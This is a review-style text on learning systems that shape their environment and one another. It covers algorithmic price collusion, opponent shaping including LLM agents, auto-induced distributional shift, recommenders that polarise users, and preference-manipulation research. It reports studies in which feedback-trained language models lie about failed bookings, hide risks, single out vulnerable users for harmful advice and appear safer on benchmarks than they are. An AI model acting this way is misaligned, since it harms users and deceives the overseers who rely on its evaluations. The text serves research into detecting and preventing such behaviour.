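Outside changes in demand can upset this balance. If profits double for one day, undercutting on that day gains 10, more than the 7.8 it loses later. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) studies a hybrid case in which demand varies for outside reasons while the sellers learn from each other. At some discount factors, the sellers can sustain high prices only in downturns, so they charge less when demand is high. Q-learners still earned more than the competitive profit. They earned more than programs trained under fixed demand when they discounted the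 future heavily, and less when they discounted it lightly.

Economists dispute how far these simulations apply to real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years at one price change a day, or about seven months at one a minute. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue, but point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete.

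The prices people would charge in the same market may be a fairer baseline than perfect competition. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) reports an experiment with both human sellers and algorithms. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. The danger therefore seems real but limited to certain markets. A firm choosing a pricing program faces a practical difficulty because its rivals' current behaviour is partly a response to the prices its old program set.

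### Steering what the other learns

Calvano and colleagues' programs influenced each other's learning without modelling it. In *opponent shaping*, an agent predicts how its behaviour will affect the opponent's next learning step and takes that into account. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA.

Let θ be a parameter of our agent's policy and φ a parameter of the opponent's, and let V(θ, φ) and W(θ, φ) be their expected returns. A *naive learner* moves θ in proportion to ∂V/∂θ, as if φ would stay where it is. But if the opponent is also a naive learner, its next step will be

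Δφ = η · ∂W/∂φ

where η is its step size. LOLA therefore tries to maximise the return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

V(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ V(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∂V/∂φ

Differentiating with respect to θ gives the direction in which LOLA moves:

∂V/∂θ + η · ∂V/∂φ · ∂²W/∂θ∂φ

The new term is the product of how much our agent gains when φ changes and how much a change in θ alters the opponent's learning step. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and a matrix. The full derivative has another term, because ∂V/∂φ also depends on θ, but Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on the direction in which the opponent learns.

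In matching pennies without memory, let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the opponent show heads. The matcher's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and its LOLA direction is

2(2q − 1) − 8η(2p − 1)

If both probabilities are 0.8, the naive part is 1.2, so a naive matcher would show heads more often. The shaping term is −4.8η, which cancels the naive part when η is 0.25. Showing heads more often would win more now but teach the opponent to show tails. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, where each player could react to the previous round, pairs of LOLA agents settled on showing heads half the time in 98.8% of cases. Pairs of naive learners never did, and their rewards kept swinging.

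The prisoner's dilemma shows why memory matters. If neither player can react to the past, our choices don't affect how much the opponent gains by defecting, so the shaping term is zero and LOLA learns to defect. Now let our agent cooperate with probability x after the opponent has cooperated and y after it has defected, while the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. From the payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The opponent's average reward therefore rises with q at the rate

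2(x − y) − 1

and it learns to cooperate only if x exceeds y by more than a half. A naive agent lowers both x and y, since cooperation always costs it something. LOLA also counts what it would gain if the opponent cooperated more. Starting from x = y = q = 0.5 with η = 0.5, the two directions are

x: −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and y: −0.5 − 2 = −2.5

so x rises and y falls, which leads towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency when both agents learned five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and earned an average of −1.06 per round, while naive learners earned −1.98, close to the payoff for constant defection. They also compared pairings of different kinds of learner, including a "second-order" LOLA agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA.

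| Pairing | Reward of the first agent | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Reasoning one level deeper than LOLA against a LOLA agent leaves both agents slightly worse off. There was therefore no sign of an arms race, at least in this game and among methods that learn in small steps.

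Another flaw in LOLA's logic is that it assumes a naive opponent, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting to being shaped. As a result, LOLA can move away from stable points where it should stay. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this failure to agents acting on the expectation that the opponent will comply. It introduces a more stable method, which restores the term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped. In the matching pennies example, that term equals the shaping term, so restoring it doubles the restraint on the matcher.

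### Looking beyond the next step

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, although an opponent may need many steps before its behaviour changes usefully. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, address this with the *active Markov game*, one of the models that can represent all four drivers. It adds to an ordinary Markov game each player's policy parameters θ and an update rule

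θ' ~ U(θ' | θ, τ)

where τ now stands for the player's latest experience: the state, everyone's actions, its reward and the next state. Our agent's action is part of τ, so it influences the opponents' future policies. If we treat the opponents' parameters as part of the state, the moving target disappears and the whole system has fixed rules. In the long run, it settles into a steady pattern or a repeating cycle of policies.

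Kim and colleagues have each agent maximise its average reward per step over this long run. The agents are in an *active equilibrium* if none could raise its average by changing its policy or its update rule. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, no agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

Whether an agent maximises average or discounted reward matters whenever its influence on another agent takes time. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players earn nothing unless they choose the same concert. Our agent gets 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky, and the opponent's preferences are the reverse. Suppose the opponent is a Q-learner that starts out choosing Stravinsky. Our agent can also choose Stravinsky and earn 1 per round, or keep choosing Bach, earning nothing until the opponent switches and 2 per round afterwards. With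 a discount factor of 0.99, holding out for Bach is better only if the opponent switches within about 69 rounds, whereas an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will wait however long the switch takes.

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, Kim and colleagues' algorithm, FURTHER, consistently reached the Bach outcome. It estimates opponents' policies and how they change from the actions it observes, then learns a policy that maximizes its long-run average reward. LILI, which also models the opponent's learning but discounts future rewards, often reached the less rewarding Stravinsky outcome. In simulated sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC, which assumes that opponents' policies stay fixed. A version for large groups also did better than LILI in battles between two teams of 25.

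The wins over MASAC reflect the combined benefit of modelling the opponent's learning and looking further ahead, while the wins over LILI reflect mainly the benefit of looking further ahead. But looking further ahead in this way assumes that nothing irreversible happens. The theory adds a little noise to learning so that every policy remains reachable from every other and the starting point eventually stops mattering. This assumption may not hold for a shop that loses money while it waits for its competitor to give in, because the shop could go bankrupt first.

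*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) argues that active equilibria are generally preferable to Nash equilibria. In one of its games, when both players choose A, each earns 2 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds. When both choose B, the rewards are reversed. Players with fixed choices average 1.5 in either pure Nash equilibrium, while players whose update rules make them alternate earn 2. However, fixed policies would also earn 2 if the state included whether the round was odd or even. The advantage in this game therefore comes from the Nash players' lack of that information, and the change in the rewards is exogenous.

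### When the rules respond to every player

In an active Markov game, the transition and reward functions stay fixed and only the players' policies change. In a *performative Markov game*, those functions also depend on the policies all the players have deployed. For example, two shops may learn to compete with each other while their customers adjust to both.

Mandal shows that the algorithm for local stability still works with multiple players if each runs its own copy. The result needs no assumption about how the environment responds or how the players' interests are related. After T rounds, every player's local gap is within the single-learner bound, where A is now the largest number of actions any player has. The bound doesn't depend on the number of players.

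Mandal's guarantee of global stability is much narrower. It covers *potential games*, in which any player that improves its own return also raises a single shared function. Drivers choosing routes through a congested city are a typical example. Even in these games, a permanent error remains, which increases with the square root of the number of players and with how strongly the policies affect the shared function. Competing shops don't usually form a potential game, so the theorem doesn't rule out that one of them would gain a lot from a completely different policy.

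### Language models that shape each other

The experiments described so far used agents with simple policies or small neural networks. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other too. Both players were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that chose each action by producing a single letter. They played several repeated games in episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode. The shaper updated only after a *trial* of five episodes, to maximise its total reward over the trial, so its training reinforced any influence on the other model's learning that raised that total. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes.

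| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma use a different scale, on which mutual defection gives each player 1. The shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further until it defected almost all the time. In Chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and the shaper got its opponent to swerve by refusing to do so itself early in training. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted stags.

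The exploited opponents learned strategies worse than ones they could have chosen without any knowledge of the shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection would have guaranteed them at least 1 per round, and in matching pennies a fair coin toss would have guaranteed an average of 0. Shapers did about as well against opponents that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time, so the result didn't depend on opponents starting out cooperative. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce this exploitation.

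Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two choices and no conversation. Much more capable models might recognise that their opponent was exploiting them, or be better at exploiting others. The results also apply only to models that keep training on their interactions. A model with frozen parameters can still adapt within a conversation, but the shapers in this study were trained to influence parameter updates.

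### Is shaping exploitation?

One objection to opponent shaping is that it requires knowledge an agent rarely has. The original LOLA requires the opponent's exact parameters and assumes a particular learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by estimating the opponent's policy from its actions, but LOLA then performed less well. In a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents with full access picked their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated policies, they did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if they collected coins indiscriminately.

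Later methods do not use a model of the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS, which Garcia Segura and colleagues built on, treats a series of the opponent's updates as one long game and learns by trial and error which behaviour yields high reward over the whole series. SHAPER does the same with a simpler network. Both methods require the agent to watch an opponent learn many times, which is easy when the opponent is a program that can be copied but hard when it is a competitor who retrains once a month.

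The other objection is that shaping exploits the opponent. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner. Yet in their prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner did better against LOLA, earning −1.54, than against another naive learner, where it earned −1.99. The language model in the same game earned a tenth of what it would have earned against an ordinary learner. Whether shaping hurts the opponent therefore depends on the game, what the shaper is rewarded for, and how far ahead it looks.

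Designers can change the reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma its highest payoff for mutual cooperation and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86 per round instead of 1. But when they rewarded a shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the stable outcome became for the shaper to cooperate and the opponent to defect. A shaper rewarded for the total does better by cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it has no incentive to withhold cooperation from a defector.

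An agent can also protect itself from a shaper. M-Qubed, another algorithm in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' survey, normally learns a best response but switches to the safest available strategy once its total losses pass a set limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would mean defecting, which limits its losses to a shaper but still lets it cooperate with a fairer partner. This works because the program has the payoffs and can calculate what it could have guaranteed itself, which a person whose habits a recommender has gradually changed can seldom do.

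Agents influence each other's learning even when they don't model each other as learners. When two naive learners play the prisoner's dilemma, each learns to defect in response to the other's defection, and both end up with the worst joint outcome.

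## Users who change in response to the system

A recommender can also change its users without modelling how they learn. Suppose the owners of a news site judge its recommender by how often it correctly predicts what a reader will click. Half of the site's 100 readers care only about football, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The rest have varied tastes, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If it learned to predict the varied readers' clicks 70% of the time, its overall accuracy would rise to 80%. But it would rise to 85% if 40 of the varied readers left the site, and to 87% if they became football fans instead.

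If the recommender's own choices drive those readers away or convert them, the learner's behaviour has changed its own inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this *auto-induced distributional shift*. A crash predictor trained in summer also faces a shift when it meets snow in winter, but it did not cause that shift. The term is broader than agent-induced change in the rules, since it also fits the robot whose log filled up with records from the east aisle.

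On the news site, readers who leave cause virtual drift, because they change only P(x), the mix of reader types x. Readers whose tastes change cause real drift, because a reader of type x now clicks on article y with a different probability P(y|x). Both are agent-induced changes of rules if the recommender's state omits readers' loyalty and interests, as it usually does. The site's average click rates could look much the same in both cases.

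### Incentives that a learner may or may not act on

A recommender that could gain by changing its users will not necessarily do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

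On the news site, there is an incentive to drive away varied readers because they are harder to predict. This incentive is hidden from a recommender that learns only from its accuracy on the current click, because it isn't rewarded for having a more predictable audience later. The recommender might still drive readers away by accident. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not drive readers away, for instance because it is too hard to work out which articles make people leave.

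A system's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because the system may not yet have learned how to act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by building two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers on every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero then has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. One that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. The higher guess adds about 0.25 to the current round's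 error and removes 1 from the next round's. A learner passes the test if it guesses zero, as it should if it minimises only its current error.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the future and defect. Despite its name, cooperation is a failure here because it represents spending effort now to make the environment more favourable later.

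Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and, after every T steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though each learner's reward and learning rule had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter T.

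Part of the explanation is that this outer loop evaluates rewards over a longer period than the learners inside it optimize for. If it compares learners after ten steps, those that cooperated on step nine earn more on step ten. But failures also occurred with T = 1, when the outer loop evaluates only one step at a time. In that case the cause is a correlation between cooperating and earning more. An agent that starts defecting earns 0.5 once, then −0.5 on every later step, while steady cooperators keep earning 0. A loop that copies the agents doing well will therefore tend to bring the cooperators back.

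Krueger and colleagues tested the two causes separately. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was above 1, as expected if looking ahead was the cause. To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here just keeps an average reward for each action. If the previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

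Those five runs belonged to a larger set of 30, and in 10 of the 30 the agent failed to learn to defect. Every run began with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this engineered start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, so they were not just slow learning. The experiment shows that a learner that gives no weight to future rewards can behave as if it did, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

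The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that makes its environment more favourable therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner. Context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and every Q-learning run passed. With a population of 10 and T = 1, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

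### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. On each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users who are interested in the top article become more likely to return. Seeing an article also makes a user a little more interested in its topic, whether or not they liked it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click.

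Over 20 trials with matching random seeds, the experiment compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, an outer loop that picked the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one kind of user left. That outcome resembles a performatively stable policy, since retraining on the remaining users would change the recommender little.

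Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender shift its users more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. The recommenders with the outer loop caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more only above that level. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit this incentive. If so, a safety test on an early, weak version of a system could easily miss the problem.

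Context swapping failed here, slowing learning when there was no outer loop and making no significant difference to the shift when there was one. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. Real users would pose the same problem because they differ from the start.

The simulated users change by construction, so the simulation can't show that real users do. It tests whether an outer loop increases the change. The loop did so only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix could change faster than users' interests.

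### When looking ahead is the point

Short-sighted learners are supposed to ignore their effect on users, but a recommender trained to maximise engagement over weeks has to take account of everything that affects later clicks, including users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use two students, Alice and Bob, to show how users' interests can be hidden from the recommender. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Let θ stand for the interests that the record leaves out. A recommendation can change θ, which changes later clicks and therefore the reward.

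Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system learns to exploit this path. Under their counterfactual criterion, a recommender does this if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on θ.

They distinguish this from *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the function that computes its reward. Here the reward function stays at one point per click, but users' responses change, and those are part of the transitions. The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering require that the agent's observations carry no information about the hidden quantity. In this case that quantity is the users' interests, and a recommender that learned nothing about them from clicks would be useless. Another remedy is to score recommendations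 against a fixed model of the user's tastes instead of real clicks, but then someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

In their simulation, the recommender picks 30 articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article this user sees multiplies the probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a factor that is above 1 on average, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way.

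If the factor is 1.1, for example, showing this user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get fewer than one click from those seven but raise the probability of a click on left-wing articles to the ceiling. The remaining 23 articles would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

Q-learning found this kind of plan. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to centrists, whom it had no way to polarise in the simulation. The pattern also appeared with four types of user that were absent from training.

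A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because they think the system could have done about as well without learning to polarise users. But the simple recommender also earned some of its reward by polarising users, since about a third of its random choices would have come from the opposing side. Training a second Q-learner on users with fixed opinions, as the definition suggests, would have been a cleaner comparison.

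### Estimating the change before deployment

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change its users, it could reject a harmful one before anybody used it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for making this prediction from records of what users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed formula turns those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on offer. The network learns by predicting the choices users actually made. To test a new recommender, the method samples a choice from these probabilities, adds it to the history, runs the recommender on the updated history, and repeats.

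In the 2022 experiments, each simulated user's tastes could be described by an angle, which started near 130°. Users near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those angles. The network was trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted fairly accurately how tastes would drift under random recommendations, although it had no data from a random recommender.

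Because predicting a change does not show whether it is bad, Carroll and colleagues also score the items a user chose against two further sets of preferences: the user's initial ones, and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. They treat the second set as a rough stand-in for how people would change without the system. They then train "penalised" recommenders to maximise the sum of all three scores.

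| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, measured by users' current preferences, but the items it recommended had almost no value by users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less. The penalty largely prevented these shifts but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss. The penalised systems have the highest sums, as expected, because they were the only ones trained to maximise that sum.

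These figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users, but a real company would have to train on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still had a far higher sum than the unpenalised one, 15.52 against 3.36. When they also used the learned model for scoring, it ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the damage, giving the unpenalised recommender 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

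Researchers could not check the method's estimates against real people's true preferences, because they can observe only clicks. The method therefore depends on an assumed formula relating the two. It still worked when the experimenters deliberately made that formula somewhat wrong, but real preferences also depend on beliefs and events that a record of clicks leaves out.

### Earlier and later preferences

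Preferences are harder to handle than a hidden variable like floor wear, because they also determine what counts as a good result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ, which includes a person's beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and which actions can change. Including θ in the state makes the transitions stationary, but someone still has to decide which R_θ to use to evaluate each action.

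In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Under his natural preferences, each step of doing nothing is worth 10 and each step of conspiracy content is worth −100. Under his influenced preferences, doing nothing is worth −100 and conspiracy content is worth 100. The table shows the totals over ten steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

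| Judged by | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| His natural preferences | 100 | −1,000 |
| His influenced preferences | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| His preferences at each moment | 100 | 800 |

Each version of Bob wants the system to treat both versions according to his own preferences. Engagement-based recommenders maximise the measure in the last row, since every click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Under that measure the system should convert him, because it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. If it looked only two steps ahead, it would leave him alone, because converting him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if one-off, irreversible influence leads to a higher long-run average reward, a system that maximises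 reward by current preferences will have an incentive to exert it once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon also has risks. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more engagement today but makes readers trust the site less afterwards. A system with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

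Judging by a person's initial preferences is not always safe either. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrived, a system that judged by his initial preferences would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to lose interest. Initial preferences can even be a reason to change someone. Derek wants to be a poet, so an assistant that judges by his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by what he wanted at the start.

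### Language models trained on approval

Chatbot companies can also get free data from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and scored the replies. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

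In the four kinds of conversation, users asked for support with personal problems, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or an opinion on politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice conversations, it learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards. In a conversation about a personal problem, it praised a pharmacist with a gambling addiction for a plan to sell medicine taken from work. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

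Most people would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problems experiment with only a few users who would. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average ratings can hide this behaviour. Suppose most users rate good advice 9 and encouragement of harmful habits 5, and the vulnerable 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 8.92. Telling each group what it likes raises the average only to 9.00, although one user in 50 now gets dangerous replies.

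The model had background notes on each user, some of which described the person as gullible, but it could treat vulnerable users differently without them. In a version where vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages, the model probed them over several turns. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Standard remedies helped less than expected. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems conversations but improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data generally worked better. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying but began discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect.

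The simulated users in this experiment judge by the same standards throughout, and the model learns which of them it can exploit, so this is mostly not a case of users changing. Williams and colleagues call the model's behavior *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on people. They trained on conversations of one or two turns, and attempts with up to ten turns were too unstable to show whether slower manipulation would appear. Real users return for months and their habits can change, so repeated rounds of training could have lasting effects on them in addition to the effects seen in the experiment.

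In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Evidence from real platforms

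A recommender can change what people see without changing what they want. Several older studies that Krueger and colleagues review concern changes in what people see. For example, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that the range of items a recommender offered its users narrowed over time. This doesn't show that users' preferences changed, because they might have gone back to their old choices as soon as the range widened.

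*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* treats polarisation as a by-product of recommenders that succeed in maximising engagement, citing Milli and colleagues (2025) among others. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's ranking showed people more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side than a chronological feed did. Readers said that these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked. This is good evidence that the ranking changed what people saw and how they immediately reacted, but it doesn't show a lasting change in their views.

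Flaxman and Goel (2015) studied 50,000 internet users in the United States and found that using social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. This correlation does not establish that the services changed users' views, because people who already held stronger views may have used them more.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds can separate changes caused by the system from changes that would have happened anyway, but their results differ. In an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 US election campaign, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, 2023) reduced exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Piccardi, Saveski and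 colleagues (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days. Showing people more or less content hostile to the other party shifted their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

The two results are compatible. One experiment changed who the posts came from and the other changed how hostile they were, and hostility may matter more. A few months may also be too short to undo views that people formed over years. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users on another experiment, by Bail and colleagues (2018), in which people on Twitter spent a month following an account that repeated the other side's views. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats hardly changed. The simulation makes both sides react equally, so it favours a polarising strategy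 more than the evidence supports.

None of these experiments tests whether a recommender learned to change people because doing so raised its score. Researchers chose the changes to the feeds, or compared an existing ranking with a simpler one. Testing for such learning would require comparing a recommender with an otherwise identical one trained to ignore its effects on users, and following the same people long enough to distinguish changes in their tastes from changes in who uses the platform. The incentive exists in simulations, and feeds have some influence on feelings, but no one has shown a link between the two on a working platform.

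### Which changes are legitimate?

Systems are often meant to affect their users. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't occur, so the device changes its own data as its designers hoped. A good teacher changes what students find interesting, and people go to therapy to change, so a system built for either purpose would fail if it left its users unchanged.

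Sometimes the same measurement can reflect either a good or a bad effect. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes a hypothetical case in which junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, while senior ones lose practice in working without it. Doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from the confirmations. Agreement between doctors and system would rise if both were getting better at finding tumours, but also if the doctors were losing the ability to notice the system's mistakes.

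Mathematics alone can't separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces Bob with Diana, who is tired and looking at her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who would forbid the conspiracy theories would allow the nudges, but a rule based only on the numbers can't treat the two cases differently, because every number is the same in both.

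A cautious designer could allow influence only if every version of the person would prefer having the system to not having it. This rule protects Bob, but it also rules out Diana's trainer, because Diana objects when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including this one, and find that each either allows some undesirable influence or forbids too much. Using people's "natural" development as the standard has a similar drawback, because it treats any improvement they would not have made by themselves as a deviation.

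Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences is less restrictive than forbidding the change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a recommender with no incentive to alter preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. Without an incentive either way, a good argument in an article could still change readers' minds, but the system would gain nothing from choosing the article for that effect. This suits a news site better than a teaching program, which needs some incentive to choose lessons that work.

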